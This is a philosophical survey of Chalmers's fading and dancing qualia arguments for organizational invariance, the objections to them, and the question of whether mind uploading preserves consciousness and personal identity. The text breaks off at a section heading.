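The argument resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so apparently a single grain is a heap. Chalmers would be making the same mistake if he had argued that replacing one neuron can never turn a conscious system into an unconscious one. He replies that he allows for a continuum between full consciousness and none. He rejects the systems in the middle for a separate reason, that they would be badly wrong about their own experience. Mogensen accepts that the argument does not have the form of a sorites.

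Others have defended sudden loss directly, by pointing out that small causes sometimes have large effects. Mogensen describes a 2024 model by Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. Vividness can settle at a level above zero only while L is at least −¼ (L is on a scale that includes negative values). At exactly that value the level is about 0.71. If L drops any further, the only level at which vividness can settle is zero, so losing a tiny amount of neural activity is enough to extinguish the experience.

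Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Also, H passes through every intermediate value on its way to zero, and the equation alone does not determine how long this takes. Chalmers anticipated the point in a 1995 footnote, arguing that even very sensitive systems change continuously and so are cases of fading. The model might still help his opponents, because if the fall were rapid, the patient would be wrong about their experience only for a moment, which is easier to believe than being wrong for months or years.

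Chalmers also argued in 1995 that if replacing a single neuron could suddenly end consciousness, surgeons could make a whole field of experience blink in and out by switching between the neuron and its chip. Mogensen thinks this may be less bizarre than it sounds, because some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them. People would not notice the gaps because they would not be conscious during them. This weakens the point about blinking but does not explain why one particular neuron should matter so much.

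### What a fading patient would believe

In a passage Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle describes a patient whose beliefs remain correct as silicon replaces their brain and their conscious experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out, "I'm going totally blind," but hears their own voice say, beyond their control, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually the patient's experience shrinks to nothing, while their body goes on behaving as before.

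Searle's patient knows that they are going blind but cannot tell anyone, so on his account fading does not require massive error. Chalmers replies that there is no room in the brain for the patient's new beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before the operation, when they helped to support thoughts such as "Nice basketball game". If the same activity now supported horror at going blind, the content of a person's thoughts would depend on their brain's material in a completely arbitrary way. Chalmers does not think Searle means that the chips support the horror.

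I find no good answer to this in Searle's passage.

 Even someone who thinks that beliefs depend on biology would expect neurons that fire exactly as before to go on supporting the same thoughts.

The patient might instead lose the relevant beliefs along with the experience. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that someone who doubts that the all-silicon system is conscious can interpret its reports as false judgments about its experience or, if meaningful speech or introspection requires consciousness, as not judgments at all. The second interpretation makes sense for a system with no experiences, since nobody is there to be wrong. It is harder to apply to Joe, who is conscious. He would see pale pink and hear himself praise the bright red uniforms, yet have no opinion about what he was seeing.

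The remaining possibility is that Joe has false beliefs about his own experience, and some philosophers think Chalmers dismisses it too quickly. People with blindness denial, also called Anton syndrome, insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not, because Joe functions exactly as a healthy person does. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this reply defines a healthy mind by its functional organization, when the dispute is about whether organization is all that matters. If Joe's introspection gives wildly wrong results, Block would say that something is wrong with it.

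Schwitzgebel suggests how introspection might go wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that one part of the brain introspects by collecting signals from the other parts about what is going on in them. If surgeons replace the visual areas with chips that produce no experience of red, the chips still send the signal that normally accompanies that experience. The introspecting part receives the signal and wrongly concludes that the person is experiencing red. On this account, we should expect Joe to make his error.

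Schwitzgebel also asks whom the argument is supposed to persuade. It is aimed at people who are undecided about whether the silicon system is conscious, so they cannot already trust the system when it says it is. Chalmers asks them to trust Joe, who says the same things and is partly silicon. They could extend their trust in ordinary people along the series towards the silicon system, or extend their distrust of the silicon system back towards ordinary people, and he sees no clear reason to prefer one to the other.

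This seems to me the most damaging objection to the argument.

Chalmers relies on the general reliability of introspection, but people have observed that reliability only in beings with biological brains. He can still say that it would be simpler if the same rule held along the whole series, and Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be more elegant. Schwitzgebel also accepts a similar conclusion, but for a different reason. He argues that humans would otherwise have to be improbably lucky to be among the few intelligent species made of the right material for consciousness.

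### Whether every patient is either conscious or not

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that experience has a quantity as well as a quality, so the amount of Joe's experience could shrink while its character stayed the same. Chalmers replies that the number of bits in the experience must still reach zero. If it falls gradually with the quantity, Joe's experience fades in the original sense, and if it stays constant until the quantity runs out, his experience disappears suddenly.

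Mogensen rejects this reply's assumption that there is always a definite answer to how much a patient is experiencing. Suppose consciousness is a particular pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. He compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle bit by bit with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it would be indeterminate whether Joe had the original vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a paler one. Joe would therefore not be a conscious person who was wrong about his experience, and no particular neuron's loss would end it.

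This works only if consciousness has borderline cases, an idea that many philosophers, including Chalmers, find implausible. Mogensen answers that evolution from single cells to humans was gradual, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be surprising.

Some philosophers hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, replacing one particular neuron ends experience suddenly. Mogensen tries to make this less strange by comparing it to writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence becomes illegible. Joe's brain might likewise become a poorer vehicle for his experience without the world looking any dimmer to him, until the experience ended.

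A different order of replacement is a problem for the indeterminacy account. If the surgeons replace only the neurons that process vision, one might expect Joe to definitely lose his sight but keep his other experiences, because the rest of his brain is still biological. He would then be blind without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole, so vision cannot disappear on its own while the overall pattern remains. This assumption is controversial too, though Chalmers accepts a version of it.

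Mogensen adds that one leading reason to reject the assumption also undermines Chalmers's argument. Some neuroscientists think activity within the visual areas is conscious whether or not the rest of the brain has access to it. If so, people can have experiences they cannot report, and introspection is less reliable than the replacement argument requires. Mogensen allows that this dilemma may be avoidable.

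### Implausible, not impossible

Chalmers says in 1995 that his thought experiments are not conclusive proof, which he thinks is generally unavailable for claims about consciousness. An opponent can accept that Joe is massively mistaken, or that replacing one neuron can extinguish a rich experience, and Chalmers aims only to show that "the cost is higher than one might have expected". He thinks fading without any change in function is probably logically possible, meaning free of contradiction, and he repeats in the 2012 reply that it is strange but not logically impossible. But he argues that it is very unlikely to be possible under the actual laws of nature.

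The 2010 article is similarly cautious. Chalmers calls it "by far the most plausible hypothesis" that full consciousness remains throughout the replacement, but he grants that the process might turn everyone into zombies. He expects few people would take that possibility seriously once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. Those friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they were conscious, however, so their behaviour alone could not show that he was right.

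## Organizational invariance and what it leaves uncertain

Even if a person stays conscious while surgeons replace every neuron, their experiences might change. A conscious upload could see ripe tomatoes in the color the original person saw in a clear sky. Philosophers call this possibility inverted qualia, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience. Anyone who hopes to keep enjoying music or coffee after uploading has a practical interest in ruling it out.

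Chalmers points out in the 1995 paper that the fading argument does not rule out inverted qualia. Joe, the half-replaced patient, is wrong about his experience because it has lost distinctions that he still claims to notice. If his reds had drifted towards blue instead, he would have lost no distinctions. Shades that he called different would still look different to him, and uniforms that he called bright would still look bright. He would only be using the word "red" for an experience that the original person would have called blue. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument, which he calls the dancing qualia argument.

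### A switch between two circuits

Suppose that Chalmers sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. As before, a series of systems connects them, each with a few more chips than the last. Chalmers considers the stages at which surgeons have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for all ten steps between them to be unnoticeable, so at least two neighbouring systems must differ in at most a tenth of their parts and have noticeably different experiences.

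Chalmers imagines that he is one of these systems and calls the other Bill. Chalmers sees red and Bill sees blue. Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a small region of neurons. Surgeons build a circuit just like Bill's and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. It receives the same inputs as the neurons it duplicates, so its state always matches theirs, but a switch determines which of the two sends signals to the rest of the brain.

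While the neurons are in control, Chalmers sees red, because the backup affects nothing. When someone flips the switch, he becomes the same system as Bill, apart from some neurons that no longer influence anything. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers must now see blue too. If someone kept flipping the switch, his experience of the apple would alternate between red and blue.

He would not notice, because the silicon circuit sends exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, and the rest of his brain works as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He does not gasp or lose his train of thought, and unless beliefs can change independently of the brain, he does not come to believe that something odd has happened. Chalmers finds it entirely implausible that a rational person paying full attention could miss so large a change in his experience, so he concludes that the two systems never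 had different experiences.

The size of the circuit matters because, if the switch swapped half of the brain, an opponent could say that flipping it creates a new person. That person would not have had the earlier experience of red and so could not compare it with the present blue. Chalmers thinks the circuit could perhaps make up as much as 20 or 25 per cent of the brain before this became a worry.

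The same set-up also counts against the possibility that silicon systems have no experience. If they had none, some pair of nearby systems would differ in how vivid their experience is, and switching between them would change how a listener hears a stadium, from a roar to a murmur and back, without the listener noticing. Chalmers considers this stronger than the fading qualia argument, because the change is immediate and striking and happens to a single subject.

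### Whether the person would notice

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real difference in such a case. If he is right, the argument fails at its last step. The explanation of Joe's error applies here too, because the parts of the brain that compare how the apple looks now with how it looked before receive the same signals whichever circuit is in control. They will therefore detect no change whether or not the experience changed.

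A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's post defended Chalmers, saying he never claimed that dancing qualia involve a contradiction, only something like being "really really weird" or "ontologically ugly". That is a fair account of his position, since he allows that the case is logically possible, though only just. Ordinary failures to notice changes do not make it much less weird. In experiments on change blindness, people overlook large alterations to a picture but see them easily once they attend to the right spot, whereas Chalmers's patient is already staring at the apple.

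Chalmers adds that if experience could change while function stayed the same, it might be changing all the time. The molecules in a neuron are constantly replaced. Evolution would have kept the neuron's function stable, but there would have been no selection pressure to keep anything else stable. We dismiss the idea that our colour experiences are changing in this way now because we assume we would notice, but an opponent of organizational invariance has to give up that assumption.

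This is a problem for anyone who ties the character of experience to fine molecular detail. It is less of a problem for someone who ties it to a feature that all living neurons share, such as metabolism, because that feature persists from moment to moment. Chalmers says function is the only principled place to draw a line, but the line between living cells and chips does not look obviously arbitrary, even if nobody can yet explain why it should matter.

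Chalmers imagines having the circuit installed, and he already knows he would tell the world that the apple stayed a constant shade of red. He thinks this report would be hard to dispute seriously. It would surely convince the person with the switch in their head, but they would give the same report even if the apple had started to look blue to them.

### Speed, history and the edges of vision

Chalmers lists a few differences between isomorphs that the switch cannot test. One is speed. A circuit from an isomorph that runs much faster than a brain could not be switched into the brain, because the two would be out of step. The experiment would still work on a slowed-down version of the isomorph, so experience could differ only if the change of speed itself changed it, which Chalmers finds arbitrary. This limitation matters more for uploading than it did in 1995, because one of his reasons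 in 2010 for giving up the biological brain is that nonbiological systems are faster. The switch would not directly test an upload that lived a year in every day.

The switch also cannot vary a person's past, so it cannot rule out that someone born in the southern hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the north sees red. Chalmers replies that events long ago would then have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain. He thinks this is coherent but sees little reason to believe it. Philosophers who think a mind's contents depend on its history could treat uploads differently from people, since an upload may have begun as a scan.

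The argument might also fail to rule out very small inversions. If only nine shades lie between a dark red and a slightly darker one, ten unnoticeable steps are enough to change one into the other. Chalmers answers that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, which surgeons could swap in a single step. He would not much mind conceding the point, because such slight differences between a person and their upload would be uninteresting.

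Finally, a person might not notice a colour change at the edge of their visual field because they were not attending to it. An opponent who relied on this would have to say that experience depends on organization when the person attends to it and on material when they do not. The colour would then presumably change back whenever the person looked straight at it.

### Simulated rainstorms and simulated computers

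In the 2010 article, Chalmers calls consciousness an organizational invariant, meaning that systems with the same patterns of causal organization have the same states of consciousness, whether the organization is in neurons, silicon or something else. In 1995 he made the more careful claim that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical ones.

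Many properties are not organizational invariants. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness requires a liquid and the computer contains only numbers that represent the positions and speeds of drops. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer just means having states that depend on one another in the right way. If it adds 17 and 25, the user really gets 42. Chalmers concludes that, in general, a good enough simulation should preserve organizational invariants, but we should not expect it to preserve other properties.

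People who doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious often point out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated computer really does compute, so it is false that a simulation is never the real thing. Neither example shows whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing, so the case for grouping it with computing depends on the thought experiments about replacing neurons.

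### Consciousness as a further fact

Chalmers combines the principle of organizational invariance with the view that consciousness is a further fact that complete physical knowledge does not settle. Mary, the neuroscientist in the black-and-white room, knows everything about the brain's organization but does not know what it is like to see red. Philosophers call this difference between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience the epistemic gap.

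Chalmers treats dualism and machine consciousness as separate issues, and he states the difference more exactly at the start of the 1995 paper. He assumes that laws connect physical systems with experience. One question is which physical properties matter in these laws. Organizational invariance is his answer, and the thought experiments about neurons address this question. A second question, to which the Mary thought experiment is relevant, is how strong the laws are. They might hold of necessity, so that experience is nothing over and above the physical process, or they might be basic laws of nature that could have been otherwise, like the law of gravity.

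In a note to the 2010 article, Chalmers separates three views about the gap:

| View | Does complete physical knowledge settle the facts about experience? | Does experience involve anything beyond the physical? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-A materialism | Yes | No | Dennett |
| Type-B materialism | No | No | Block |
| Property dualism | No | Yes | Chalmers |

A type-A materialist thinks that if Mary knew all the physical facts, she would learn no new fact from seeing red. A type-B materialist thinks she does learn something, but about a physical state she had already studied and now knows in a new way. A property dualist thinks she learns about a property her science left out. Chalmers says most materialists in philosophy are type-B, so the claim that there is a gap in knowledge is much less controversial than his dualism.

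Any of these views is compatible with organizational invariance, and property dualists and type-B materialists can also reject it, as Block is inclined to.

Chalmers calls his 1995 position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, but that experience need not be reducible to organization. He leaves open whether the law has a physicalist or a dualist explanation.

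### Dennett: if organization is enough, why a further fact?

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, mostly leaves the singularity aside. He praises the article's clarity and treats it as a mystery story and "a cunningly devised intellectual trap" whose solution, if it is one, comes only at the end. The mystery for him is Chalmers's view of consciousness. According to Awret's summary, Dennett thinks Chalmers's own work on gradual replacement shows that the further-fact view is unfounded. If it is absurd for experience to fade or dance while organization stays the same, Dennett sees no reason to keep believing in an epistemic gap and thinks Chalmers should become a type-A materialist.

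Chalmers gives two reasons why the fading and dancing qualia thought experiments don't establish type-A materialism. First, fading and dancing qualia are strange but logically possible, and type-A materialism requires them to be logically impossible. Second, even if they were impossible, the thought experiments would show only that if a brain is conscious, its silicon isomorph is too. The epistemic gap between silicon and experience would then be as large as the gap between neurons and experience, and someone who starts with no gap would end with none.

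Let F be the organization of Chalmers's brain and E his experience of red. The thought experiments support the claim that if one system with F has E, every system with F has E. To conclude that his silicon isomorph has E, Chalmers also needs the premise that he has E himself. He knows this from seeing red, not from reasoning about F, so the thought experiments give him no way to derive E from F.

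Someone in Dennett's position could still argue for the first answer. Chalmers finds it incredible that experience and judgement could fail to match for even the second it takes to flip a switch. One explanation for why they match is that experience is nothing more than judgements and reactions. Chalmers instead explains the match by a law of nature. His critics can fairly object that the law is an extra assumption, but a materialist who rejects it has to explain why Mary seems to learn something when she first sees red.

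The rest of the exchange is less friendly. Dennett says that mere logical possibilities do not deserve serious attention, and Chalmers replies that they mark the difference between type-A and type-B materialism. Dennett then offers seven psychological explanations for Chalmers's resistance, among them faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers answers that people who share none of his circumstances, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and symposium contributor Ray Kurzweil, have the same reasons for believing in the gap.

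### Kurzweil: nearly the same combination

According to Chalmers, Kurzweil, one of the best-known advocates of the singularity, accepts that there is a hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all. He separates it from the easy problems of explaining what the brain does, such as how it tells colours apart or controls speech. He thinks it takes a "leap of faith" to ascribe consciousness to anyone else, and he regards zombies as scientifically irrelevant because nobody could observe the difference between a zombie and a conscious being. He also thinks that machines that appear conscious will almost certainly be conscious.

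Chalmers cites this as evidence that his own combination of views is not a personal quirk. Kurzweil's view is close to his, but not identical. Chalmers describes Kurzweil as accepting a gap in knowledge, which a type-B materialist could also accept, but does not attribute property dualism to him. Kurzweil also judges whether a machine is conscious by how it appears. A lookup-table machine might pass that test, but Chalmers's thought experiments would not support the claim that it had experiences.

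### Brown: zombies in a simulated world

The philosopher Richard Brown discusses a short piece from 1990 in which Chalmers imagined creatures who live in a simulated environment while separate processes do their thinking. If these creatures looked inside their heads, they would find no brain controlling their behaviour and would conclude, as Descartes did, that mind and matter are distinct. Brown points out that they would reach the same conclusion if they were zombies. Chalmers agrees and calls the arrangement process dualism, because it involves two kinds of process and need not involve consciousness. Brown had already argued in the blog post *The Singularity and Simulation* that if this is what "nonphysical" means, even zombies can have nonphysical properties, so such properties do not threaten physicalism. Chalmers told him that this was only one kind of dualism, and not the kind at stake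 in the zombie argument.

In Chalmers's zombie argument, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. Chalmers argues that if zombies are possible, experience must be something over and above the physical. Materialists usually answer that zombies are impossible, but Brown thinks that some materialists can accept them. If biological materialism is true, consciousness is a biological process, and a perfect simulation of a conscious person would not be conscious. Brown says that if the simulated world reproduced our physics perfectly, the simulated person would also be a physical duplicate of the original, and therefore a zombie, while materialism would still be true.

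Chalmers rejects the claim that the simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original, because the original's brain consists of neurons and the simulation runs on silicon. The two share only their functions, and a biological materialist already expects functional duplicates without consciousness. People inside the simulation would think they had brains just like ours, but Chalmers compares them to the inhabitants of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet, who use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is not water because its chemical composition is different.

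The reply is consistent with what Chalmers says elsewhere about simulated worlds, though the two may seem to conflict. In his annotated list of papers on AI and computation, he summarises *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) as arguing that most of our ordinary beliefs would be true even if we lived in a simulation. People in a simulation who say that they have neurons are right, because they use the word for digital things. We use it for biological cells, which the simulated people don't have.

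On the biological view, two systems could match in every function that physics describes and still differ in consciousness because of what carries out those functions. Chalmers concedes that this makes the view a variant of Russellian monism, which traces consciousness to the intrinsic nature of physical things rather than to what they do. A materialist who thinks physical things have no nature beyond what they do could not make this distinction, and would have more reason to side with Brown.

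Awret describes Brown as arguing against organizational invariance. In this particular argument, Brown assumes that biological materialism is true and works out what would follow for zombies. The argument gives no independent reason to think that an isomorph would lack consciousness.

### Sugar, perfect copies and living cells

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher trained in biology, replied to Chalmers in *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014), published in the same volume that reprinted the uploading chapter. His usual comparison is with photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every reaction in a leaf without producing any sugar, and Pigliucci thinks consciousness may likewise depend on what the brain's parts are made of. Chalmers can agree about the sugar because it is a substance and, like wetness, doesn't depend on organization alone. The comparison works against the view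 that simulating a process always reproduces its products, but it only restates the disagreement with Chalmers. A critic still has to explain what happens to a person who is switched between neurons and chips.

Peter Godfrey-Smith has challenged the reasons people give for substrate neutrality, the view that it makes no difference to a mind what it is made of. He and Chalmers discuss this in connection with the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. Chalmers (2024) reports that Godfrey-Smith uses doubts about perfect simulation and substrate neutrality to question whether anyone could simulate humanlike brains. Chalmers answered that the hypothesis does not require perfect simulations, so doubts about them do not count against it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, replied that he aimed to show that some of the reasons for believing in substrate neutrality, probably the main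 ones, are not good reasons.

Chalmers's answer may be enough for the simulation hypothesis, but it does not help someone who wants to upload, because the fading and dancing qualia arguments both assume that each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaces would have done.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do if the system were divided into pieces. Proponents call this quantity Φ (phi) and hold that the detailed structure of causes and effects determines what the experience is like. They calculate Φ for physical components such as neurons or transistors, so a machine's program matters only through its effects on those components.

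When an upload runs on an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the processor updates the simulated neurons a few at a time. According to the theory, the hardware therefore consists of many small, barely integrated fragments, whatever it is simulating. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues used the theory to analyze pairs of very simple systems in which one, a basic computer, perfectly simulated the other. The two behaved identically, but by the theory's measure they did not have the same experience. The team concluded that a computer could simulate a person's neurons without having the person's experiences.

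Integrated information theory, like Chalmers's view, makes consciousness a matter of causal structure. On both accounts, a machine with physical artificial neurons, connected as the brain's neurons are, could be conscious. They differ over whether a program running on an ordinary computer can have the brain's organization. By Chalmers's 1995 definition, it can. The computer's memory holds a state for each neuron, and changing one neuron's stored state would change the states that depend on it at the next step. Proponents of integrated information theory do not count this dependence, because the influence passes through a shared processor.

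Chalmers can extend the replacement series to address this disagreement. A single processor could take over the work of all the chips, just as one record-keeper could take over the work of his tiny people. If the theory is right, the person's experience shrinks or vanishes along the way while their reports stay the same. Its proponents accept this because they hold that consciousness can change while behaviour doesn't, but they then face the objection that Chalmers raised against biological theorists.

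How much this should worry someone considering uploading depends on how good the theory is, and researchers are sharply divided about that. A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 tested the theory against a rival and contradicted important predictions of both. If the theory is correct, the hardware matters a great deal: artificial neurons that stay in the skull and signal to each other directly might preserve consciousness, but the version of nanotransfer that sends all the processing by radio to an ordinary computer would not.

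### Biological naturalism

Searle used the name "biological naturalism" for the view that brains cause consciousness as stomachs cause digestion. The neuroscientist Anil Seth revived it in a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on conscious AI, and developed the case in a 2026 essay for the magazine *Noema*. He argues that computer designers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, but that evolution did not separate the two in brains. A brain's activity and tissue shape each other, so it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. Seth also links experience to the brain's work of keeping a living body within the limits it needs to survive. He presents this as a plausible alternative to functionalism and does not claim to have proved it.

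Seth applies this to neural replacement. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon substitute might need a silicon metabolism. If he is right, ordinary chips cannot form a functional isomorph of a brain, and Chalmers's principle could be true without implying that an upload running on them would be conscious.

Block's version, also from 2025, challenges the principle more directly. He suggests that consciousness may depend on the electrochemical mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, and not on the computations alone. Simple animals that share these mechanisms might then be conscious, while a machine that performs far more sophisticated computations might not be. An isomorph could also lack experiences, so Block has to accept that a switch could turn off part of someone's experience without their noticing. He is willing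 to accept this failure of introspection, which Chalmers regards as a serious drawback.

### Systems that are not copies of brains

The principle of organizational invariance applies to systems that share the organization of something already known to be conscious. Chalmers acknowledges that it does not identify which features of that organization matter. A full theory would have to explain which kinds of organization give rise to experience, and to which experiences. An AI system designed from scratch is not an isomorph of any brain. The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments don't apply to it, because no series of small replacements that each preserve every function leads from a person to such a system.

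The principle does bear indirectly on these systems. If a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious, then being made of silicon does not rule out consciousness, and a sceptic about some other machine needs a different objection, such as that it lacks the right kind of memory or has no lasting goals.

Chalmers reasoned this way in a 2023 essay on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. On mainstream assumptions about consciousness, he thought it reasonable to give the models of the time less than a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, because they seemed to lack features such as recurrent processing and unified agency. He put the chance of conscious successors within a decade at 25 per cent or more, and warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Companies have since released far more capable models, and his lower figure may not apply to them.

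## Destructive uploading and the argument from a surviving original

If Chalmers is right about consciousness, a computer running an exact functional copy of a woman's brain has the experiences she would have had. But she may still have died if technicians destroyed her brain to make the copy. The arguments about fading and dancing qualia concern what kind of experience a system has, not whose experience it is.

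Chalmers imagines a twin who has the same organization as he does but is a different person. Being David Chalmers is therefore not an organizational invariant, so a computer could copy his organization perfectly without being him.

The twin example does not show that an upload would be someone else, because the twin's mind matches Chalmers's but nothing in it came from his. An upload's memories would come from the original brain through the scan, and many philosophers think that a causal link of this sort makes someone the same person from one day to the next. The dispute is over which kind of link a person needs to survive.

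### Theories of personal identity

Chalmers mentions two extreme answers. If survival required exactly the same matter, a person would cease to exist as soon as their brain exchanged a single molecule. He doubts that anyone believes this. If it required only the same sort of conscious states, it would make no important difference to him whether someone killed him or his twin. Most theorists think survival takes some kind of continuity over time, and he describes three families of theory:

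- On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or organism survives intact.
- On psychological theories, a person survives if the right sort of psychological continuity holds, with memories preserved and later mental states caused by earlier ones.
- On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, subject to various constraints.

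Philosophers often test these theories on teletransportation. In Parfit's version, he presses a button on Earth, and a scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. A radio signal carries the information to Mars, where a machine uses new matter to build a replica who remembers pressing the button. This procedure preserves the body's physical organization, whereas uploading preserves only its functional organization in a different material. Anyone who thinks that teletransportation kills the traveller therefore has at least as much reason to think that destructive uploading kills the person uploaded.

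| Theory | Teletransportation | Destructive uploading | Nondestructive uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Death | Death | The person stays in the original body |
| Psychological | Survival | Survival, if the upload is conscious | Disputed, since both beings continue the person's psychology |
| Closest-continuer | Survival, if the machine destroys the original | Survival, if the upload is conscious | The person stays in the original body |

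These are the verdicts that supporters of each theory are likely to give, and nobody is logically bound to all of them.

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson defends the biological side by arguing that an animal can replace all its atoms over the years but cannot lose them all at once and go on existing. Nobody could send a dog by telegraph, for example. A scan may leave an organism unharmed or scatter its atoms, but either way the organism does not travel with the information. If people are organisms, or brains, they cannot travel that way either.

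The philosopher Mark Walker thinks that people care less about their bodies than this suggests. In *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), he imagines that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours, which will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens offer to make a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most of the people he has asked would save the replica. He stipulates that you choose selfishly and would rather live with the effects of the stroke than die, so he concludes that people who choose the replica must expect to survive as the replica.

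In Walker's second case, scientists discover that alien machines have been vaporizing each sleeping person every night and putting an exact duplicate in the bed. Walker expects that people would still think they had lived for years, and that nobody would refuse to look after their children because they themselves were born that morning.

These cases are better evidence about what people care about than about what makes them the same person. Parents would presumably keep looking after the children whether or not the children had strictly been born that morning, because the children would still need them and nobody else would be better placed to care for them. Walker admits that the stroke case will not convince everyone who ties survival to the body, and that the nightly replacements may not refute their view.

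In a note, Chalmers reports results from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked 931 professional philosophers about personal identity. Of these, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. The rest were undecided or unfamiliar with the issue, thought there was no fact of the matter, or gave some other answer. On teletransportation with new matter, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

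| View of personal identity | Teletransportation is survival | Teletransportation is death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 33% | 47% |

The answers mostly follow the theories, though the figures imply that about a quarter of those who answered "death" favoured a psychological view. Some of them may have thought a scanner and a radio signal are the wrong sort of cause to carry a mind from one body to another. When the 2020 survey asked about uploading, which the 2009 one had not, more respondents called it death than survival.

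### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers's argument for the pessimistic view starts with an upload that leaves the original unharmed. Suppose technicians uploaded Dave yesterday without damaging his brain or body, so that today there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally regard himself as the original and DigiDave as at best a copy. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and his place among Dave's friends. The natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not.

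Now suppose that the technicians had destroyed the brain. They would have made DigiDave in the same way from the same information. The argument runs:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

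"Identical" here means numerically identical, so nobody can refute the argument by pointing out how alike the two are.

BioDave's opinion gives the first premise little support. DigiDave also remembers going into the clinic, and if they woke in rooms that looked the same, with DigiDave's simulated, neither could tell from his memories which one he was. A better reason to accept the premise is that BioDave has the body Dave had yesterday, and that body has stayed alive throughout.

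The second premise assumes that whether DigiDave is Dave should depend only on facts about Dave, DigiDave and the process that connects them. Destroying the brain afterwards seems to be something that happens to BioDave, and it is hard to see how it could affect whether DigiDave is Dave.

### Survival as the closest continuer

A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise. While BioDave is alive, he is the being most closely related to Dave, so he is Dave. If the technicians destroy the brain, DigiDave is the closest remaining candidate, so Dave survives as DigiDave.

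Chalmers expects some people to find that this theory makes survival "an unacceptably extrinsic matter". Suppose DigiDave starts running on a computer in another city as soon as the scan ends. The scanning equipment is supposed to destroy Dave's brain, but it may fail. On this theory, whether Dave wakes up in the computer depends on whether the equipment worked, even though DigiDave's thoughts and history would be the same in both cases.

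Some facts about a thing do depend on its rivals. A manuscript can become the oldest surviving copy of a poem because a fire destroys an older one, without any change in the manuscript itself. A closest-continuer theorist can say that being Dave is partly a fact of this kind. But people do not usually care about being Dave the way a library cares about owning the oldest copy. Someone who dreads death wants to know what will happen to them, and it is odd to answer by describing the condition of a body elsewhere.

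The theory also needs a rule for ties. If the technicians destroy Dave's brain and start two identical uploads at the same moment, neither is closer to Dave than the other. Walker notes that even the philosopher Robert Nozick's version of the theory gives no way to choose between such replicas. Dave would apparently survive if the technicians started one upload but not if they started two.

Some psychological theorists avoid choosing by requiring that a person's psychology continue in only one later being. Olson objects that this would make nondestructive uploading fatal, because two people would then be psychologically continuous with Dave and neither could be him. BioDave would be a new person with false memories, even though his brain had only been scanned. Olson adds that Martians could be scanning his own brain now and running the copy, in which case, under this requirement, he would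 cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

A theorist could add that whenever there are two candidates, the one with the original body is the original person. That gives the expected result for BioDave, but Olson considers it arbitrary. If a person can survive destructive uploading without keeping any of their matter, the theorist needs to explain why matter should count only when there is a second candidate.

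### Saying that both are Dave

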